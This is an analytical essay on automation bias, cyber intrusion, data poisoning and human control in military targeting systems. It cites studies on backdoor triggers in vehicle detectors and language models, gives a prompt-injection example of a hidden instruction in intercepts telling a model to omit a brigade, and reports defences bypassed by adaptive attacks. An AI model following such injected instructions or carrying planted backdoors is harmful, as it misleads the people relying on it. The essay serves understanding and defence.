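On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group in the Red Sea, and the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been attacking the group with drones and missiles. The first jet's two crew members ejected before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

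The Indian defence institute CAPSS (2026) says all the units involved had modern IFF and Link 16, a radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions. But neither was working reliably on the Gettysburg. Link 16 had failed for about three hours that evening, and the ship's IFF had faults, including showing out-of-date replies. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know IFF was failing. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the launches so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

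Observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and the crew mistook the first one for an anti-ship cruise missile.

A missing IFF reply is good evidence of a missile only if the IFF equipment works. Suppose 2% of friendly jets fail to answer a challenge and missiles never answer. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the crew's own equipment cannot process replies, silence is equally likely from both and is not evidence of either. A crew who don't know about the fault will still treat the silence as strong evidence of a missile.

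The group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what was supposed to be a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The two launches were only about a minute apart, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second.

Investigators found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense (2025). They put most of the blame on the commanding officer and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything he could have known. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), stressed that there had been too little joint training and no "forceful backup", as subordinates did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. The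 Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

The machine, the crew and the links between units were therefore all at fault. The IFF software problem affected other ships too. The evidence of automation bias is stronger than in the Tornado case, because the investigators thought the captain had enough information to see that firing was wrong. But the published report is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot fully check that judgement.

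### The friendly-fire cases of 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. All six airmen survived, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). An early New Lines Magazine article, *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems*, considered a Patriot battery the most likely cause. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the case who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, a pilot probably made the mistake. It is unclear whether the F-15Es' IFF was on.

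Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reported that Iranian pilots later claimed their own raid had caused the confusion. This could be true, but they made the claim on Iranian state television and had an obvious reason to take credit.

On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot ejected safely. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reported that the finding was preliminary and that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. According to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, an unnamed official confirmed that American forces had fired on it. No public information so far links either case to a false track on a battle-management system.

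### Whether the fixes worked

Hawley does not think armies should give up automation. Operators who had to approve every shot could not keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This made another mistake less likely, but crews often have no time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is approaching. The rule was never tested in that war because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles and Patriot did not fire again.

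Other changes kept the automation but were meant to make its mistakes easier to catch. The Army added oversight of engagement decisions and now teaches crews that Patriot can be wrong and how to question its labels. British commanders recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting software on its air-defence ships and started 15 training initiatives.

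There is good evidence that some of these measures address real causes. The British board's finding about Mode 4, for instance, implies that a working transponder would have saved the Tornado. With a warning light, the crew would have known about the fault and could have followed the existing procedure for returning without IFF.

It is harder to show that the overall risk has fallen. If Patriot still hit friendly aircraft at a rate of two in 11 engagements, it would have about an 11% chance of hitting none in another 11. Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still not much longer, and that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Those tests are more informative than a short run of combat without accidents, because the testers know which tracks are false and can count how many the crews catch.

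## Intrusion and corrupted data in command software

The false tracks on Patriot's screens in 2003 came from its own radars and software. An opponent could create similar tracks by breaking into the software or corrupting the data it uses, without flying a decoy or transmitting a false signal. Decision-support systems give an opponent more ways to do this than a missile battery does, because they draw on far more sources.

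### What Maven does

The best-known decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US military. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains how such systems work. They collect sensor reports, satellite images, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units, and sometimes social media posts and data from commercial suppliers. The software links entries that seem to concern the same object and stores them in a shared database. It can then show an artillery officer a list of likely threats, ranked by priority, with the units best placed to attack each one. Once the officer has chosen, the software can write the order in the right format and send it.

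The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, without much success. By 2022 it was central to how the corps selected targets. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every American combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or field) had licences for it. Other countries have comparable systems, including Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender.

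Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. For 1,000 targets, that would be a change from two people per target to 50 targets per person. Many of the 2,000 were probably copying and formatting information, so the number of people checking it may have fallen by much less. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still list less time for cross-checking as a risk.

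According to media reports, Maven helped sustain the fast pace of American strikes in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The software reportedly includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. Public accounts do not include how many of Maven's suggestions the staff rejected, so it is hard to judge how much checking went into the final decisions. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the American research institute IAPS, warns that corrupt data can lead to attacks on the wrong target even when a person formally remains in control.

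### Breaking into the software

An intruder who can edit the shared database could delete a tank's record, shift its recorded position by ten kilometres or relabel it as a bus. Every screen that draws on the database would show the same error, so officers could not find it by comparing screens.

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed tests in which Pentagon teams tried to break into new weapons. The teams found serious weaknesses in nearly all the major weapons they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two people got in within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and some weapons still had their factory passwords, according to KPBS's *Cyber Tests Showed 'Nearly All' New Pentagon Weapons Vulnerable To Attack*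 (2018).

The testers also went largely unnoticed. One weapon had an intrusion alarm that detected them, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. The operators of another weapon did not suspect an attack when the system crashed, because it often crashed.

Officials in charge of the weapons believed their weapons were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic, according to HSToday. Some of their objections were reasonable, since testers do not always start where a foreign intruder would. But GAO thought the known weaknesses were probably a small part of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every weapon and the tests did not cover the full range of threats. In 2021 GAO found that the Pentagon was testing more, but that three of the five weapons contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when they were signed.

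Newer command software has had some of the same problems. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) combines radio, planning, drone and mapping applications from many companies in one display. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, had a prototype working eight weeks after it won the contract. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk", given the likelihood that an opponent could gain lasting access undetected.

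BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli complaining of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

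Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and the company had already dealt with the problems as a normal part of development. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had simply turned on security features that the first prototype lacked, and accused whoever leaked the memo of bad faith (Washington Technology, *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, 2025). Palantir, a partner in the project, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Reuters (2025) that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

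None of those who replied denied that the prototype had been insecure. The developers quite plausibly fixed most of the flaws within weeks, since turning on access controls is much easier than inventing them. The missing log is harder to dismiss, because without one the Army could not have established whether anyone had already misused the prototype's data.

The Army has since expanded the project. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the shared data system under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026). An official argues in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than moving too fast. Officials told Axios that they now scan every application's code before admitting it and keep scanning afterwards (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). In a recent test, monitoring software detected one application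 behaving strangely and isolated it while investigators looked for signs of a break-in. Isolating the application is the right response to a suspected intrusion, but the officials did not say what the investigators found.

### The reported intrusion in Syria

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a building in eastern Syria that Israel believed to be a nuclear reactor, and returned without loss. Some weeks later Aviation Week suggested that the aircraft had got past Syria's air defences with something like Suter, an American system for breaking into an opponent's air-defence network from the air. A Suter operator could reportedly see what the enemy's radars were detecting, or take control of the radars and point them away from approaching aircraft.

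The magazine relied on unnamed people in the American aerospace industry and retired officers, who seem to have based their claims partly on what Suter could do. A later article in the same magazine reported that the Israelis had jammed and bombed a radar near the Turkish border, which might have opened a gap in radar coverage without any network intrusion. Another theory, also from anonymous sources, was that somebody had built a hidden off switch into the radars' computer chips. Israel acknowledged the bombing in 2018 but did not confirm that it had broken into the network.

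These explanations require different kinds of access, and no public technical evidence favours any of them. The case shows that well-informed people considered such an intrusion feasible in 2007, but it is poor evidence that one took place.

An intrusion of this kind would probably also be hard to time, for general reasons. Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist, argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that when hackers improve the speed of an operation, the size of its effect or their control over it, they tend to make the other two worse. Hiding a bomber from a radar network requires a large effect at an exact minute, with no earlier sign to alert the defenders. Months of preparation might achieve this, but a routine software update the day before could undo the work. Maschmeyer's *Subverting Skynet* (2022) examines autonomous weapons, whose dependence on software gives an opponent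 the chance to exploit them.

### Poisoned training data

An opponent who cannot break into a military network may still be able to corrupt what its models learn from. If the opponent poisons a share *r* of the training examples, the training process minimises:

(1 − *r*) × *L*(genuine) + *r* × *L*(poisoned)

Here *L* is the average error on each group of examples. Suppose the poisoner relabels pictures of tanks as trucks. The correctly labelled pictures of tanks still train the model to recognise tanks, so the poisoner needs many false labels, and the model will then do badly in ordinary tests. A backdoor avoids this conflict by adding a distinctive mark, called a trigger, to the relabelled pictures. If the attack works as intended, the model calls a tank a truck only when the trigger is present, and performs normally in tests without it.

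In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested data poisoning on software that detects military vehicles. They collected 1,456 public pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and trained two widely used detectors on them. In the poisoned versions of the training set, 20% to 40% of the pictures contained a small coloured patch and were labelled "military truck" whatever they showed. The researchers then added the patch to test pictures and counted how often the detectors reported a truck.

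| Share of pictures poisoned | Attack success | Detector's score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94–95 |
| 20% (one detector only) | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| 30% | 17–39% | 77–86 |
| 40% | 35–52% | 62–77 |

The score, out of 100, combines missed objects and wrong labels. At the highest poisoning rate, the attack worked about half the time at best, but the detector was so inaccurate that any competent test would have exposed the problem. The detectors also labeled vehicles as trucks about as often in clean pictures as in pictures with the patch, and sometimes more often. They had apparently learned from the false labels in general without linking the patch to trucks, so the attack mostly failed as a backdoor.

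A much larger experiment on language models, described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), had a more worrying result. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a rare trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, aiming to make the models produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

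The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it had trained on more than 20 times as much text and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of that text. A likely reason is that the trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so adding genuine text provides no examples that contradict the poisoned ones.

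It is easy to train a model to produce gibberish, and easy to notice when it does. The researchers cautioned that the result might not hold for much larger models or for subtler behaviour, such as omitting one kind of vehicle from a summary. A developer's later training might also weaken the backdoor.

The two studies' estimates of how much poisoned data is necessary differ less in absolute numbers than as shares of the training data. Even 40% of the full collection of 1,456 pictures is only about 580, and the training set was smaller. Nobody knows whether 580 pictures would have any effect in a collection of a million. If the false labels caused most of the effect, as Liezenga and colleagues suspect, more genuine pictures should dilute it, but a backdoor that depended on its trigger might survive.

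Publishing a few hundred documents on the open internet would be easy, but getting them into a military training set would be harder unless the military starts from a commercial model or public data. Liezenga and colleagues note that building military detectors without such material is slow and sometimes impossible. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, warns that American target-recognition and intelligence systems are vulnerable to data poisoning, and also considers its possible use by the United States against others. Researchers at the AI Now Institute had already argued that opponents could easily manipulate commercial models in military use (Defense One, 2024).

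### False reports in live data

Unlike poisoning, which has to happen before or during training, false live reports can mislead a sound model. In 2020, Jacob Simpson argued in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, that Australia should prepare to deceive enemy software that detects unusual activity. If Australian planners learned what triggered the software's warnings, they could keep their activity just below that level. If the software kept updating its baseline for normal activity, they could shift that baseline gradually.

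Suppose the software raises an alarm when an air force flies 30% more sorties than its average over the previous ten days. A jump from 100 sorties to 150 in one day would trigger it. If the number instead rises by 2% a day, it reaches 150 in about three weeks but stays only about 11% above the ten-day average, so there is no alarm. Comparing the numbers with those of a year earlier would catch the increase, but it would also raise alarms whenever routines changed for innocent reasons. Human analysts can make the same mistake. Before attacking in October 1973, Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal until Israeli intelligence regarded them as routine.

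Simpson thought the greatest benefit would be the enemy's loss of trust. One successful deception might lead commanders to second-guess everything their software recommended, which would slow them down even when the software was right. He may have overestimated this effect, because automation bias inclines people to trust automated systems. The Patriot crews of 2003 kept relying on their system after it had shot down a friendly aircraft.

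Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that as armed forces come to depend on AI to analyze very large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy in its own right, with potentially profound consequences for civilians who use the same data. They point out that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting such systems, and that even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

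The Iranian example helps explain why civilian data is at risk. A country without spy satellites has to rely on commercial imagery, maps, news and social media. This gives its opponent a reason to falsify those sources, even though airlines, aid agencies and ordinary people also depend on them. Rich armed forces use public data too. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, calls it almost a cliché that the US military's AI platforms are only as good as their inputs.

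Merchant ships, and sometimes warships, broadcast their positions by radio, and public websites map them. In June 2021 these broadcasts appeared to show a British and a Dutch warship sailing from Odesa to within a few kilometres of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported in USNI News that live webcams showed both ships still in Odesa. Nobody has established who faked the tracks. Software that relied only on the public feed would have recorded two NATO warships approaching a Russian base.

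International law gives civilian data uncertain protection. The law of armed conflict permits attacks only on military objectives, which include objects whose use makes an effective contribution to military action. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective* argues that data can qualify. On that view, an army that uses a public shipping feed to choose targets could make the feed a legitimate target. Many lawyers instead hold that data is not an "object", in which case the ban on attacking civilian objects would not protect civilian data.

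Different rules apply in peacetime. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* considers whether poisoning China's data would violate the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. It concludes that whether the poisoning is coercive depends on the outcome the United States intends, and that whether the data is public or private makes little difference.

### Instructions hidden in text

Opponents can also manipulate language models using plain language. In prompt injection, an opponent places text where a model will process it and words it so that the model follows it as an instruction instead of analysing it. For example, an intelligence officer might ask a model to summarise 500 intercepted messages, one of which contains an instruction to leave out a certain brigade. The model receives the officer's request and the messages as one stream of text. Developers train models to distinguish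 between them, but nothing strictly enforces the distinction.

Researchers have shown many times that prompt injection works on civilian systems. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that hidden text on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat follow an outsider's instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests, but attacks designed for each one got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The results differed for the same reason that a detector's error rate on random clutter differs from its error rate against an opponent who chooses its inputs.

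The harm from an injection depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it can only write summaries, the officer gets a misleading summary and may notice that a brigade is missing. If it can also change the shared database or send messages, a hidden sentence could have much the same effect as an intruder with a password.

An opponent can also mislead a language model with false content that contains no hidden instructions. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites covering 14 American states. Researchers think its operators want AI chatbots to absorb the articles and favour certain candidates. A foreign army could try the same with invented reports of troop movements. Unlike most voters asking about a local race, military analysts usually have other sources to compare the reports with.

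### What opponents have done in war

No public evidence confirms that anyone has poisoned the training data of a military system in wartime, or used prompt injection against one. Both attacks are known only from laboratory research and civilian products.

The confirmed wartime break-ins stole information or cut communications. On the morning of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems on the Viasat network, which Ukraine's armed forces used. In August 2023 Ukraine's security service said it had stopped Russian military hackers from using captured tablets to get into the army's combat data systems. British, American and other allied agencies then reported that the hackers' malware searched the tablets for military applications and copied data from them. Neither operation is known to have put false tracks on anyone's screen, as the Syrian case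 of 2007 would have done if it happened.

Decoys and false satellite signals are confirmed battlefield cases of false live data. But nobody has publicly traced a wrong recommendation by Maven, or by any similar system, to data planted by an opponent. Igloo White is the closest case among older systems, but the story of the tape recorders is doubtful.

This lack of cases is only mildly reassuring. An attacker with access would want to keep it secret in order to keep using it, and the victim would not want to reveal the weakness. The victim might not know about the intrusion, since a corrupted entry that leads to an attack on an empty field looks much like an ordinary intelligence mistake.

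### Tracing, cross-checking and testing data

One defence is to record where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. A sensor can attach a digital signature, a code computed from the report and a secret key. If an intruder without the key edits the stored report, the code no longer matches. If a false entry does get through, the records help staff find every recommendation that relied on it. But a valid signature confirms only which device sent the report and that it hasn't been altered, so a camera that photographs an inflatable tank will still produce a correctly signed picture of a tank.

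Cross-checking can catch the inflatable tank if a different kind of sensor looks at the same spot. Its value depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose the odds that a missile launcher is in a certain wood are 1 to 99, and each report of it is ten times as likely if the launcher is really there. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 1,000, raising the probability to about 91%. If all three come from one social media post, they multiply the odds by only ten, raising it to about 9%. Software that treats them as independent will still calculate 91%. An opponent can exploit this by planting one story and letting others repeat it.

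Filtering the training data has limits too. Liezenga and colleagues built AutoDetect, a program that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary photographs. It tends to reconstruct artificial patches badly, so it looks for areas with poor reconstruction. Given one poisoned and one clean picture from the military collection, it rated the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. But it barely detected the smallest patches, and the researchers had inserted every patch digitally.

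Filtering would be much harder if only a few pictures were poisoned. If a collection of a million pictures included 250 poisoned ones, a filter that caught 90% of poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones would flag 225 poisoned pictures and about 50,000 clean ones. The developer could discard everything flagged, losing about 5% of the data and leaving 25 poisoned pictures, which may be too few for a backdoor to work. But discarding unusual pictures may also remove those of genuine vehicles in unusual conditions, which matter most for training.

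Red-team tests, in which a friendly team attacks the system as an enemy would, find problems that designers overlook. GAO's 2018 findings came from tests of this kind, and US Army Cyber Command has assessed NGC2's defences alongside the system's field trials. Such tests help only if somebody acts on the results, and GAO found that one programme had fixed just one of the 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment.

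The Pentagon has also reduced its capacity to oversee weapons testing. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO reported that the independent office responsible had lost much of its staff in 2025, and that those who remained had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The shortage is more serious when software may contain a backdoor, because ordinary performance tests will not reveal it and testers have to search for a trigger they have never seen.

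Armies can also keep a simpler method alongside the software. During the NGC2 trials at Fort Irwin in California in 2026, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. An intruder who altered the database would not affect a whiteboard updated from voice radio reports, unless somebody copied positions onto it from a tablet.

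## The argument against machine-only decisions, and the replies

A whiteboard beside the tablet is a modest precaution against software that may be wrong. For weapons, several researchers and campaigners want a stronger one: a person who approves each use of force, or who can at least stop it in time. Their argument has five steps:

1. Automated systems have flaws that an opponent can exploit.
2. In a war, opponents look for those flaws.
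3. Identical copies of a system share them.
4. A machine can do a great deal of damage before anyone notices that something is wrong.
5. A person should therefore approve the use of force or be able to stop it.

Scharre made the fullest version of this case in 2016. He argued from safety, leaving aside whether autonomous weapons are lawful or moral, and assumed they would work as intended most of the time. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) stressed how easily opponents can fool machine-learning systems. He added that someone who takes control of one drone may be able to take control of every drone that runs the same code. He wanted armed forces to keep machine learning out of target selection for the near future and use it for jobs such as logistics.

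In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) described the human operator as a fail-safe. The title refers to an experiment in which a model labelled pictures of school buses as ostriches after researchers slightly altered them, a mistake no person would make. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a US law based on this argument that would guarantee an operator at least five seconds to decide.

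The argument against machine-only decisions can hold even if machines are more accurate than people on average, because it concerns how many mistakes happen together and how long they continue.

### Ten errors or a thousand

Scharre's central point is that people differ from one another. One person's mistake can kill many people, but he thinks thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make "precisely the same mistake in precisely the same way".

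Suppose 1,000 operators each make one decision, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong. They will make about ten errors, and the chance of more than 20 is well under 1%. Suppose instead that 1,000 copies of a program make the decisions. The program has one serious flaw, and there is a 1% chance that the opponent has discovered it and can use it against every copy. The average is still ten errors, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000.

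Most real groups fall somewhere in between. If *n* decision-makers each have a chance *p* of error, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them (0 if their errors are independent, 1 if they always err together), the variance of the number of errors is:

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With 1,000 decision-makers and a 1% error rate, the standard deviation is about 3 errors when the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0 and about 99 when *ρ* is 1. A correlation of only 0.05 raises it to about 22. Operators who learned the same drill and look at the same display will not err independently, so an army's own training can remove much of the protection that human variety offers. The Patriot crews of 2003, whom the Army had taught to trust the machine, are an example.

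Machines can also fail together without interference from an opponent. Scharre recounts that when eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Nobody had found the problem in testing, although the date line was well known.

An opponent still has to reach a thousand machines to make them all fail at once. A plywood decoy fools only the drones that fly near it. False satellite signals cover a much wider area, and an intruder who corrupts a shared database or software update could affect every copy at once, so the argument from shared flaws is strongest for these attacks.

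### How long a failure lasts

Scharre measures risk partly by the damage a weapon could do before someone corrects it. He compares two weapons that home in on radar transmissions. HARM is an American missile that flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar its operator has chosen. The Harpy is a drone that can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack a radar nobody has chosen. If both had a flaw that made them mistake civilian radars for military ones, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to come across a civilian radar.

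A Harpy can hit only one wrong target because it destroys itself in the attack. A reusable drone could continue. If it carries *M* missiles, attacks *r* targets a minute and runs for *t* minutes before someone stops it, the number of wrong attacks could reach:

min(*M*, *rt*)

A system with eight missiles that attacks once every two minutes would make five wrong attacks during a ten-minute delay. If it has lost contact with its operator, it could fire all eight missiles. An operator who has to approve each attack may well get the first one wrong, but can refuse the second after seeing the result.

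Scharre thinks human control kept Patriots from shooting down more friendly aircraft in 2003. This is plausible for the Tornado shooting, since other aircraft could also have met the Patriot's broad criteria for a missile. He considers the cause of the F/A-18 shooting too rare to have recurred. But nobody can test what a fully automatic Patriot would have done, and the people in charge did not prevent the second shooting, 11 days after the first.

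### What a person can add

A person can add outside context. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov was right because he knew how an American attack ought to look, which the satellite data could not show. It is less certain that he prevented a war, because nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a report of an attack.

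People can also doubt their instructions. On 17 April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E launched a camera-guided weapon at what headquarters had told them was a radar site in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording showed a church and nothing identifiable as a radar. The wrong coordinates were apparently a mistake, but the crew would have had the same chance of catching coordinates that an intruder had planted.

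Delay can help even when the operator has no special knowledge, because it gives other information time to arrive. But a machine can also delay a decision. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when a price falls too fast, and on one day in August 2015 they did so over 1,000 times. The benefit of delay is therefore a reason to slow a weapon down, but not to involve a person unless that person can use the time.

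It is hard to say how much time is enough. ARI cites research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and gain little after about seven. One of its main sources is a laboratory study of drivers looking at traffic. Deciding whether a blip is a missile or a friendly jet with a broken transponder is probably harder, and the useful information may not be on the screen.

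The F-15E crew needed only nine seconds, but they had been guiding the weapon themselves and knew what they expected to see. The Patriot crew that mistakenly shot down the Tornado had about a minute by the British account, though ARI puts it at less than ten seconds. So preparation and access to other sources of information can matter more than a few extra seconds.

People may also make a machine's decisions worse when time is short. Scharre notes that teams of people and computers once played chess better than computers alone in slow games, but when players had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and sometimes introduced errors.

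An operator who has only a few seconds can usually add only delay. Operators stay doubtful longer if they have a clear idea of what the target should look like. Outside context helps only if the operator already knows it or can ask someone. Operators also respond more alike under pressure, because people in a hurry fall back on what they have practised, and everyone in a unit has practised the same thing.

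### People are deceived too

Ukraine's Patriot units deploy dummy launchers and radars made of painted wood, metal and broken parts. Soldiers stay nearby to move the dummies around, and tend to them after a strike so that the Russians think they have hit something valuable. Two American officers working with Ukraine, who described the practice for the Modern War Institute at West Point, explain that the dummies do not have to be very good because jamming and air defences leave Russian drone crews and analysts with low-resolution video.

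Russian officials claimed in May 2025 to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later that year they claimed as many as five more. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots. The officers take this as evidence that the decoys work. It probably is, but officials exaggerate, and a "system" in such a claim could be a single launcher or radar, so the claims aren't a reliable count of how many dummies Russia mistook for real systems.

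Maurin deceived people without building anything. On the night of 5 January 2025, he radioed from a command post in Pokrovsk, knowing that the Russians were listening, pretended to be in a trench at Kotlyne and asked for help. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, leaving a bunker to search the trench. Until then, the Ukrainians had not known who held the bunker.

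People do not reliably detect deception. The dummy Patriots are a particular problem for Scharre's argument because Russian crews and analysts seem to have kept making the same kind of mistake for years. They see the same poor video and all want to hit a Patriot, so their errors are probably far from independent.

But people and software have different weaknesses. An approver can still catch something like the altered school bus, which fools only the software. An opponent who has to fool both has fewer tricks to choose from. People's mistakes also tend to spread more slowly. Maurin's call moved two soldiers in one trench, and he would have had to make another call to move any others.

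### When people are too slow

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that as long as a person makes the decision, the whole process runs at human speed, and that an opponent who lets the machine decide could be orders of magnitude faster. The article's best evidence comes from computer security. According to an industry tracker it cites, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026.

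That is a good reason to let software repair other software without waiting for human approval, but it is weaker evidence about physical weapons, which spend most of their time travelling. If a drone takes 20 minutes to reach its target, a five-second approval makes the attack 0.4% longer. If a ship detects a missile 20 seconds before impact, the same approval takes a quarter of the available time. Queues can cause more delay than individual decisions. One officer who spends five seconds on each of 1,000 targets needs 83 minutes, although ten officers would need only about eight.

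Those who want human control mostly accept automated close-range defence. Amoroso and colleagues accept Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, which shoot down incoming weapons, and ARI would exempt defences that must act without delay. In 2016, Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire under human supervision without waiting for approval.

Even fast defences sometimes leave time for a person to decide. The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and blocks firing in their direction, which it does more reliably than a person could. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and presses a button. The objection that people are too slow therefore applies to fewer weapons than its supporters suggest, though it is decisive for some.

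### When jamming cuts the link

A drone that needs its operator's approval is useless if the two lose contact. ARI calls this the strongest military case for autonomy, because a drone that can operate without approval can continue its mission. The problem is practical, since Ukraine and Russia both jam communications heavily.

If a drone starts choosing its own targets whenever it loses contact with its operator, an opponent can control when and where it does so. The opponent can jam the link and then show the drone a decoy.

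Scharre describes three ways to program a drone for the loss of its link. It can attack only targets that a person has already approved, as a cruise missile does. It can also have permission to defend itself with limited force, or to attack anything that matches its instructions. The first option preserves much of the military value, since fixed targets such as bridges and headquarters are still there after the link fails, but the drone can't attack mobile targets that nobody has seen before, such as a missile launcher on a truck.

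Loss of communications is also seldom total. Short-range radio is harder to jam, so an operator in a nearby aircraft or vehicle may be able to approve targets when a distant headquarters cannot. This puts the operator in more danger, and small drones far behind the front may have no friendly vehicle near them. Requiring approval for those drones is a real military disadvantage. Cutting the link on purpose, which some people suggest as a way to keep hackers out, does not stop malware from getting in during maintenance, and it leaves no way to call the drone back.

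### Approval in name only

The Cipher Brief argues that having a human reviewer repeat the machine's work would lose most of the speed, but that it is unclear what the reviewer is for otherwise. A person looking at a list of targets generated from thousands of intercepts and images can notice an obviously odd one but cannot verify the reasoning behind the rest.

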